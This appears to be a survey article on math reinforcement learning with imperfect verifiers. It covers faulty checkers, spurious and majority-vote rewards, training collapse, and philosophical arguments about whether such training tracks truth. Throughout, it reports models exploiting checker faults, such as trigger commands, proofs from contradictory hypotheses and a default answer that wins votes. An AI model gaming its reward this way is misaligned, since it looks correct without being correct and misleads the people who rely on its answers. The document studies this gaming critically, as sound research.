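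The `apply?` fault resembles a trigger phrase, because a common command could earn a reward without a finished proof. A policy would probably use it mostly on goals it couldn't prove, so the conditional advantage would be negative. The arithmetic results suggest that the outcome would then depend on how often the policy wrote the command before training. If the policy rarely wrote it, the command might disappear, as "let me verify" did. If the policy wrote it often, the policy might collapse.

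A policy is more likely to exploit a faulty checker when the theorems are difficult. In the arithmetic task, the policy was right about a fifth of the time at the start, so honest responses could earn reward as well as those using the trigger. If the policy cannot yet prove a theorem and the checker accepts just one false proof in a group of eight attempts, that proof would receive an advantage of +2.65. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks in which hacking succeeded most readily when honest solutions rarely earned reward.

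If faulty formal statements are each wrong in a different way, they resemble the leaky programming tests, and the policy may learn little from them beyond the individual problems. Statements with contradictory hypotheses are more dangerous because they all reward the same shortcut, which is to prove the conclusion from the contradiction. A policy that learns to look for a contradiction first might still prove sound statements just as well, so its accuracy on them might not reveal the habit.

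Researchers could test these predictions by training a prover with a harness that ignores one extra axiom and recording the result of the full axiom check alongside the reward. Lean would then determine whether each proof was complete, providing the true reward as the arithmetic program did for the sums.

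## Training gains from random rewards and majority votes

The experiments with faulty checkers mostly measured success by a policy's score on new problems. A higher score shows that the policy answers more of them correctly, but not that it learned any mathematics from the checker's verdicts. The policy may have learned to put its answers in the required box, to make more use of a method it already knew, or to recall answers from its original training text. Researchers can test this by training the same model with a reward that carries no information about which answers are right. If the score rises almost as much, most of the gain did not require correct verdicts.

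### Large gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. (They are a different team from the one behind DeepSeekMath-V2.) The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The right answer | +29.1 |
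| Majority vote | The answer the model gave most often before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | A wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with probability one half | +21.4 |
| Format | Any response with a non-empty box | +13.8 |

A random reward has J = 0, so the theory for random errors predicts no learning on average. Even if most of the responses it rewarded happened to be right, that would not explain why accuracy rose, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, and most of the responses it penalized would have been right too. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses at random also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

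Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained less from these rewards on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to its score and true labels added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, true labels clearly helped most, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

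Some of the improvement may reflect a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, after comparing the papers' scores with official releases and standardized evaluations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the question comes in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it already had without that format.

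Researchers have proposed three explanations for the rest of the gain.

### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although the code was never run and the model had to make up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on responses with code and much lower on the others (35.0% in the paper's table, 28.0% in its text). During training with random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

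They then tested whether writing code caused the improvement. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding any response that contained "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, although the same trigger word had caused a collapse in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues. The difference fits Egashira and colleagues' account of conditional advantage, because responses with code were more often right in the Qwen experiment and nearly always wrong in the arithmetic one.

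Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from responses containing "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect labels still produced the full gain on MATH-500. The researchers suggest that training also made other useful habits more common, such as avoiding repetition.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how a random reward can favor any habit. Clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the allowed ratio of new to old probability runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Above 1.2, further rewards no longer raise the token's probability, but penalties still lower it. Below 0.8, further penalties no longer lower it, but rewards still raise it. Random rewards and penalties cancel on average within this range, so any net effect comes from tokens outside it.

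Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two tokens. A token with probability 0.5 can leave the band at either end, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 can leave only at the bottom, where the net push is upward, because its upper limit would be 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore tends to protect tokens that the model already strongly prefers.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in accuracy and use of code within 650 steps. But runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed, and some improved by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the revised version from February 2026 attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping and says they do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

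Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They used the same main training settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

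The successful runs without clipping are stronger evidence than the calculation, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain. The calculation compares the typical sizes of the two terms, but under random rewards the larger term averages out to zero. A much smaller term that always favors the same tokens could still add up over hundreds of steps.

### Benchmark problems in the training data

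Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

Given the same share of the text, Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none of the newer ones from AIME 2025 or a 2025 edition of LiveMathBench. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training text. Training could then raise the score by making the model better at retrieving memorized answers, much as Mang and colleagues suspected in responses with miracle steps. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and studies how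 such training might trigger the retrieval.

Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems at random, with 5 or 10 steps each, so that the model could not recall the answers from its training data. The answers often had many decimal places, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of a reward of 1 or 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the reward was accurate. Random rewards produced unstable training with little or no gain, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

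They conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. The evidence for contamination is strong, but the arithmetic test can't fully separate the two explanations. Besides being new to the model, long decimal calculations are a different kind of task from competition problems, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 may not help with them. Writing code without executing it, for example, doesn't make a ten-step calculation easier. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark problems were changed, which it could not have done by recalling the original answers. It may have memorized types of solution as well as particular answers.

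### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong relative to their training problems. They trained a version of Llama-8B that had already been taught to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, then dropped sharply as training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when the researchers switched to harder training problems from past AIME contests.

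These results show that the effect is not specific to Qwen and that contamination is not enough to produce it. They don't rule out contamination as a cause, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base and its teacher.

Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the useful signal a random reward destroys. In a group of G responses of which n are right, a perfect checker would give the right responses rewards that exceed the group mean by a total of n(G − n)/G. The expected loss under random rewards equals this total. For a group of 16, it is 4 when 8 responses are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. They infer that strong models lose less and therefore benefit more from random rewards.

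The formula explains why training is smoother for strong models, but not why they improve. The expected loss equals the entire useful signal, so on average a random reward does not favor right answers, however strong the model is. The loss is also 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 responses are right, so by this measure very weak models would do as well as strong ones. The experiments are better evidence than the theory that improvement is linked to model strength.

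*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens instead of mathematics. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on separate problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

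The questions contained no problems, so the policy cannot have learned from them how to solve problems. The instruction presumably led it to write in the style of a mathematical solution, and the updates made that style more common. Part of the gain may come from better formatting, since the instruction also specified how to present the final answer. Random rewards can therefore help models outside the Qwen family when the prompt brings out a useful habit.

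The three explanations are compatible. Clipping could strengthen whichever habits a model has, contamination could make recall one of those habits, and a strong model has more good habits to strengthen. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. All the studies attribute much of the gain to what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

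True labels may contribute more than the remaining 7.7 points on MATH-500, because training with them may reach a similar score by changing the model in a different way. With true labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and then gradually less, as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something random rewards do not provide.

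### Rewarding the most common answer

A majority-vote reward needs no answer key. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the policy answers each problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it earns a reward. The method trains directly on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

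At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The dice problem, whose answer is 1/3, shows how both can be true. Suppose eight responses give these answers:

| Answer | Responses | Majority-vote reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five different wrong answers | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The majority label, 1/2, is wrong, yet five of the eight rewards are right because the other wrong answers don't match the label. When the label is right, all eight rewards are right. For 92% of all rewards to be right when 37% of labels are, about 87% of the rewards must be right on the problems with wrong labels. This is possible when the policy gives many different wrong answers.

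The 92% figure makes the reward look better than it is, because most of the correct verdicts are zeros for wrong answers. In the example, the two responses with the wrong answer 1/2 each receive an advantage of +1.73 and the only right response receives −0.58, so this group reinforces only wrong responses. Majority voting can still help overall, because when the majority is right, it gives the same rewards as a perfect answer key, and what the policy learns from those problems may carry over to others.

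The method also treats every minority answer alike. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this discards information about the other answers, including correct ones, and that on complex problems the most common answer can come from a systematic mistake. For example, if most responses used the earlier argument from remainders to find the probability of a multiple of 5, the majority answer would be wrong.

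### Why long runs collapse

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such a mistake can grow. A popular wrong answer earns the reward, so its share of the votes increases and it becomes more likely to win the next vote. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of responses to the dice problem give 1/2 and 35% give 1/3, and that each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5:

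| | 1/2 | 1/3 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After one update | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| After two | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| After three | 69% | 18% | 13% |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.69, while true accuracy falls from 35% to 18%. Majority voting strengthens whichever answer is ahead, so the same process would have made the policy more accurate if the correct answer, 1/3, had started with the most votes.

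He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards that come from the model itself, including majority votes. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training on large problem sets eventually collapsed with every such reward, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

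A drop to 2.4% is hard to explain by wrong majority answers on individual problems alone, since the policy should improve on problems where the majority is right. The policy can probably also learn ways of producing agreement that work on every problem. If it gave the same default answer to every question, every vote would be unanimous and every response would earn 1. All the advantages would then be zero, so the reward would no longer push the policy to change.

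He and colleagues still find these rewards useful for training on small sets of test problems. They also propose using the number of steps before collapse to measure how good a model's existing knowledge is, and thus how well it is likely to respond to reinforcement learning.

Average accuracy can hide a loss of problem-solving ability. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. The models had become more consistent on problems they could already solve.

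*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes monitoring each problem for warning signs, such as how dominant the leading answer is and how often that answer changes. These measures need no answer key, but they can't distinguish a stable correct answer from a stable wrong one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods without outside information can delay a collapse but cannot correct a consistent mistake.

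### Adding a Lean proof to the vote

*JURY-RL* (2026), the Lean-based method from the previous section, rewards the policy's most common answer only if the system can prove it correct. In the dice example, rewarding the answer 1/2 would require a proof that 18 of the 36 outcomes have a sum divisible by 3. That statement is false, so a faithful translation of it has no proof, however many responses agree. If Lean gives no conclusive result, the method discards the majority answer and assigns other rewards that average zero over the group. This keeps training stable without treating an unproven answer as correct.

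Gupta and Joshi report that the method matched true labels for two more models. Training was more stable than with the other label-free methods in the comparison. Yet about 15% of the answers that the formal check accepted were wrong. If the kernel and harness worked correctly, most of these errors probably came from translating the question and answer into Lean, though some of the answers used for scoring may also have been wrong.

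An outside check can therefore be useful even when it makes mistakes. A wrong answer doesn't become easier to prove as it becomes more popular, so the check breaks the feedback loop that drives majority voting toward collapse. This protection would weaken if the policy learned to produce answers that the translator tends to mistranslate into provable statements.

Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also found that limited outside information can help, depending on how researchers use it. True labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. A tool-based check with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved on majority voting when researchers used it to weight the votes, but made the results worse when they used it to exclude answers.

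The near tie between JURY-RL and true labels doesn't show how much mathematics the models learned from either. Several rewards, including one that ignored the model's answers, brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B close to the score it reached with true labels. Training the same models with random rewards and testing them on problems newer than their training data would show how much of JURY-RL's gain came from the Lean check.

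## Philosophical arguments on whether such training tracks truth

A policy tracks truth if it gives answers because they are true. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people, namely what must connect a true belief to the facts for it to count as knowledge. Their proposals give more exact meanings to "because they are true".

These proposals concern beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that people can reasonably attribute simple mental states such as beliefs to chatbots unless specific evidence counts against it. One objection is that models learn only to predict the next word and do not value truth. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies that training may still reward truth, though imperfectly. But we can apply these conditions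 to a model's answers without deciding whether it believes them.

### Sensitivity, safety and reliability

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief tracks the truth if it meets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as follows:

- If the claim were not true, the person would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

Philosophers call the first condition sensitivity. A related condition, safety, requires that the person could not easily have believed the claim falsely. Alvin Goldman instead proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs.

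A thermometer stuck at 20 °C gives the right temperature in a room that the heating always keeps at 20 °C. Its reading is not sensitive, because it would still show 20 °C if the room were colder. The reading is safe if the heating could not easily fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), reliability can mean how often a process is right in actual use, or how often it would be right in other circumstances as well. The stuck thermometer is perfectly reliable only in the first sense.

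A benchmark score measures how often a policy is right on one set of problems. A policy could score 95% and still be like the stuck thermometer if it relies on a shortcut that happens to work on nearly all of them.

It's also unclear which process to assess for reliability, which philosophers call the generality problem. Before training, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often in responses with code than across all its responses. A response with code belongs to both groups, so the reliability we assign to it depends on which group we choose.

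### Flawed derivations and Gettier cases

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can be both true and justified without being knowledge. In a standard example, someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. The person has good reason to trust the clock and gets the time right, but only by luck.

The flawed solution to the reflection problem is similar. It undid two runs instead of six, and its reasoning reached the correct answer by coincidence.

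But the person reading the clock, unlike the policy, made no mistake in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closer case, in which someone starts from justified beliefs and happens to reach a true conclusion through confused reasoning. That conclusion isn't justified, whereas the belief in a Gettier case is justified but still isn't knowledge.

A person who reads the model's answer can be in a genuine Gettier case. Suppose a user knows that a model is right 95% of the time on such problems and accepts its answer without reading the derivation. If the answer is correct, the user has a justified true belief, but if the derivation was flawed, the belief may be true only by coincidence.

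The comparison also becomes weaker as training continues. Each reward makes the flawed solution more likely, so the policy may eventually answer this problem correctly every time. Its success on this problem is then no longer luck, but the method still works only by coincidence. If the end point stays the same, the method gives the right start for 3, 6 or 9 runs and a wrong one for every number in between.

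### Truths that could not have been false

Most philosophers think that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. This makes sensitivity hard to apply, because we would have to ask whether the policy would still answer 1/3 if the probability in the dice problem were different. Two fair, ordinary dice could not give a different probability, so there is no possible situation in which to test this.

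Under the standard theory of such "if" statements, any belief in a necessary truth is automatically sensitive. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that believing a necessary truth is "an infallible method of being right", however one came to believe it (quoted in Clarke-Doane 2016, *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*). The philosopher Hartry Field objected that we can reason sensibly about some impossible cases. For example, if the axiom of choice were false, certain theorems that depend on it would fail. But this kind of reasoning doesn't show what a language model would write if arithmetic were different.

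Safety has the same problem. In an example from *Global Safety*, a woman enters 12 × 13 into a broken calculator that shows random numbers, and it happens to show 156. Her belief that the product is 156 could not have been false, so it counts as safe, although she doesn't know the product.

Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson responded by widening the condition to cover other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced. The calculator could easily have shown 146, so the woman's method was not safe. Philosophers still disagree about what counts as the same method and which other beliefs matter. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's version still fails for necessary truths.

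This wider condition is much easier to test on language models than on people. Researchers can sample more responses to the same problem, change its numbers, or train the model again with a different random seed. These tests can give different results. For example, a policy that uses the argument from three remainders may answer the dice problem correctly every time but fail when the problem is changed to ask about multiples of 5.

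### Benacerraf's problem

Paul Benacerraf's "Mathematical Truth" (1973) raised a more general problem about how anyone can know mathematics. He assumed that to know something, a person must be causally connected to the things that knowledge is about. If numbers exist outside space and time, they can't cause anything, so it is hard to see how people could know about them. The argument has lost much of its force because philosophers have largely abandoned the causal requirement. Goldman, who introduced it, never meant it to apply to mathematics.

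Field restated the problem without the causal requirement. He grants that mathematicians have true beliefs and reasons for holding them, then asks what explains the match between those beliefs and the facts. He argues that if no explanation seems possible even in principle, this undermines the beliefs.

Clarke-Doane doubts that this challenge can undermine mathematical beliefs. Evolution may have made our basic ones inevitable. If so, they are safe, because we could not easily have held different beliefs and the truths could not have been different. They are also sensitive, in the trivial sense that Lewis described. Mathematics also appears in our best scientific theories, including any that explain why people hold mathematical beliefs.

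Clarke-Doane proposes a principle called Modal Security, according to which information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. *Modal Security* (2020) defends this principle against several possible counterexamples. Clarke-Doane doesn't claim that the principle shows our mathematical beliefs to be true or justified. A religious believer could defend theological beliefs in the same way, if the theological truths were necessary and the believer could not easily have held other views.

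Benacerraf's causal problem is less serious for a language model than for a person, because the model's answers are causally connected to textbooks, answer keys and the programs that checked its work. The problem remains for the people who wrote these, but models don't add a new one.

But the appeal to inevitability is weaker for models. Clarke-Doane (2022), in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, argues that the challenge to explain our reliability arises to the extent that our beliefs could easily have been different. A developer can change the rewards by editing an answer key, and in some of the experiments with planted errors, small changes to the checker completely changed what the policy wrote. However, Qwen models still did well on new problems after training with almost entirely wrong labels, so many of their answers seem to depend little on the checker.

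### A debunking argument about training

A debunking argument challenges a belief by explaining where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true, but its origin gives no reason to hold it.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies this reasoning to values. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value, and she asks how that influence relates to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there is no relation, our values could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence. The claim that selection favored people who grasped the truths is a scientific hypothesis, and she argues that a simpler one explains more, namely that people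 who valued their children's survival left more descendants whether or not they were right to value it.

Published debunking arguments about AI have had other targets. Dale and Saad are concerned with which human values AI systems should follow, and Grzankowski and colleagues examine arguments that use a model's training history to deny that it has a mind. A search found no published version about models' mathematical answers. The following version adapts Street's argument to them:

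1. RLVR makes responses more likely when the checker accepts them.
2. The response, the checker's code and any stored answer fully explain why the checker accepted the response. The explanation doesn't need to mention whether the answer is true.
3. If we can explain why a model gives its answers without mentioning their truth, then the origin of those answers gives us no reason to believe them.
4. Therefore, the origin of the model's mathematical answers in RLVR gives us no reason to believe them.

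The conclusion doesn't imply that the answers are false, and it doesn't weaken any support they get from the model's original training text. However, one could make a similar argument about next-word prediction, which rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true.

Street's reasons for preferring the simpler hypothesis also apply here. She points out that it explains judgments many of us now reject, such as favoring one's own group, as well as those we accept. Similarly, the checker's acceptance of answers explains both the correct sums in the arithmetic experiment and the habit of opening with "Certainly", while the truth of the answers explains only the correct sums.

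Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, argues that evolution plays no essential role in Street's conclusion and links her argument to the challenge from Benacerraf and Field. Causal history matters more in the argument about training, because researchers can read the checker's code, find a fault, fix it and train another model.

### Replies to the argument

One reply rejects premise 2 because its explanation leaves out where the reference answer came from. The reference answer to the dice problem is 1/3 because someone counted the outcomes or used another method that gives the right result, so the truth helps explain why the key says 1/3 and why the checker accepts it. Street compares the influence of evolution on our values to wind and tides pushing a boat that is trying to reach Bermuda, but in mathematical training someone chose what to reward. Lean's rules also preserve truth, so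 if its axioms are true, a correctly working kernel accepts only proofs of true statements.

This reply works when the checker is right. But if it required only that mathematics appear somewhere in the explanation, it would also apply to wrong answers. If the answer key contained a typo, a full explanation of why the computer accepts the wrong answer would also use arithmetic. The reference answer has to depend on the truth, so that a question with a different true answer would have a different entry in the key. Premise 2 is therefore false for carefully solved problems but true for mistaken entries and trigger words.

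Another reply is that valid methods are the easiest general way to get answers accepted. A policy can't memorize the answers to an endless supply of new problems, but it can learn to count outcomes, which works on every dice question. Street herself accepts that evolution favored true beliefs about fires and predators, because mistakes about these could be fatal. Similarly, a policy loses reward when the checker catches a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' derivation supports this reply if valid reasoning earns the reward more often than invalid reasoning does.

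Whether a valid method is the easiest way to pass depends on what else the checker accepts and what the model already knows. Writing "Certainly" was much easier than learning to add decimals, and recalling a memorized answer is easier than any derivation. The reply is therefore strongest when the problems are new and varied and the checker has no fault that the model can exploit on many of them.

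The remaining reply is that the conclusion is true but doesn't matter much, because anyone can check an answer whatever its origin. A valid proof typed at random is as valid as one by a famous mathematician. Street considers a similar reply, that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. She answers that this means judging some values by others with the same origin, like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

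Her answer is less of a problem in mathematics, where people can often check a result with a tool that the training didn't affect. For example, someone can list the 36 outcomes on paper. But running a proof through the same harness again would repeat any faults it has, and a grader from the same family of models may make the same mistakes as the policy.

Checking also can't certify answers that nobody checks. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper on what AI systems write about their inner states, points out that people treat models' factual claims as testimony even when they haven't verified them. For such answers, the best evidence is how often independent checks have found the model right on similar problems. If people check 100 randomly chosen answers and find 95 correct, another answer to the same kind of problem is probably correct, whatever the model was rewarded for. That evidence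 is much weaker for a different kind of problem, because a shortcut that worked before may fail.

The argument also seems to prove too much unless we limit it. Children learn multiplication partly from teachers' marks, and the answer sheet fully explains why a teacher marks an answer correct. We still take this training as a reason to trust their multiplication, because answer sheets are usually right. Dale and Saad note that critics of evolutionary debunking arguments make a similar objection, that those arguments would undermine too many other beliefs.

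The Modal Security principle implies that learning that training rewards acceptance would undermine a model's answers only if we also had reason to think the model could easily have been wrong. Clarke-Doane tests the principle on a machine that labels sentences as logically valid or invalid. Its earlier labels have all proved right, and it labeled the last five sentences valid. A trusted source then reports that the machine was stuck for those five. If the sentences are valid, the machine could not easily have been wrong about them, because they are necessarily valid and a stuck machine could not easily have labeled them otherwise. Yet the report still seems to undermine our trust in those labels.

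His reason is that if the machine had received an invalid sentence while it was stuck, it would have labeled that valid too. Similarly, a policy that has collapsed into giving one default answer may be correct on a particular problem, but it would give the same answer to other problems.

### Varying the checker instead of the truth

Researchers can't change the truth about dice, but they can change the checker. The answer key with one consistent mistake, suggested earlier as an experiment, gives a practical test. They could train two copies of a model on the same probability problems, one with correct answers and one with answers that treat all cases as equally likely. Then, without giving any reward, they could ask both copies for the probability that the sum of two dice is a multiple of 5, which is 7/36:

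| Trained with the correct key | Trained with the faulty key | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7/36 | 1/5 | The answer depends on the checker |
| 7/36 | 7/36 | Something other than the faulty key determined the answer |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | The model already made this mistake, and training did not correct it |

The researchers would need many questions and several training runs, since one answer could be due to chance. They should also test the models at several points in training, because the result may depend on how long a model has been trained. The training process always follows the checker, so the test can only show how closely a particular trained model follows it.

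If the second model keeps answering 7/36, it has not simply learned the checker's rule. But it may be relying on a textbook in its original training data instead of working out the answer. Researchers could investigate this by changing that data too, which would be much more expensive, or by using problems unlike any in the textbook. However many sources they changed, the model might still depend on another one that is correct.

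An answer of 1/5 would not be fully conclusive either. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests, perhaps by memorizing the questions, but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. But they warn that a failure can have other causes. Models have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", for example, because they process words in chunks. A model trained with the faulty key might answer 1/5 when a question resembles its training problems, but 7/36 when asked to list the outcomes. Researchers would have to ask the question in several ways to find out whether the model had lost the correct method or only stopped using it by default.

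### Truth and provability

Rewarding proofs that a checker accepts can at best train a policy to track what is provable from the checker's axioms, which isn't always the same as what is true. Everything provable from true axioms is true, but the reverse doesn't hold. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system like Lean's leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor refutable. If every such statement is either true or false, as most mathematicians assume, then some true statements can never be rewarded because they have no proof in the system.

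Whether such training tracks truth depends partly on what mathematical truth is. Developers could train one policy with the continuum hypothesis as an added axiom and another with its negation. Each axiom is consistent with standard set theory if that theory is itself consistent.

A standard realist believes in a single universe of sets, in which the hypothesis is either true or false. On this view, one of the policies is learning to prove some false statements, though nobody knows which policy. According to Clarke-Doane, realists typically don't accept either the hypothesis or its negation, because neither clearly belongs to the best overall account of our mathematical beliefs.

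A pluralist thinks both policies can be right. In Mark Balaguer's version, called full-blooded Platonism, every consistent mathematical theory is true of some mathematical objects. The two policies would then prove truths about different kinds of sets. Field agrees that such views answer his challenge, because any consistent beliefs we might have had would have been true. On this view, the choice between consistent sets of axioms in training could never lead a policy to falsehood, though contradictory axioms, kernel faults and unfaithful statements still could.

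Pluralism does not make a faulty answer key correct. Realists and pluralists agree that the probability of two fair dice summing to a multiple of 5 is 7/36, because anyone can count the outcomes. Most competition problems are like this, so the dispute about axioms hardly affects them.

Pluralists must also decide which objects a question is about. Suppose ZFC is consistent, and consider again the theory that adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". A pluralist can hold that this theory is true of some unusual objects that behave much like numbers. But someone who asks whether ZFC is inconsistent is asking about ordinary finite proofs, and the added axiom would be false of those. A proof in that theory could pass the kernel and still give the wrong answer.
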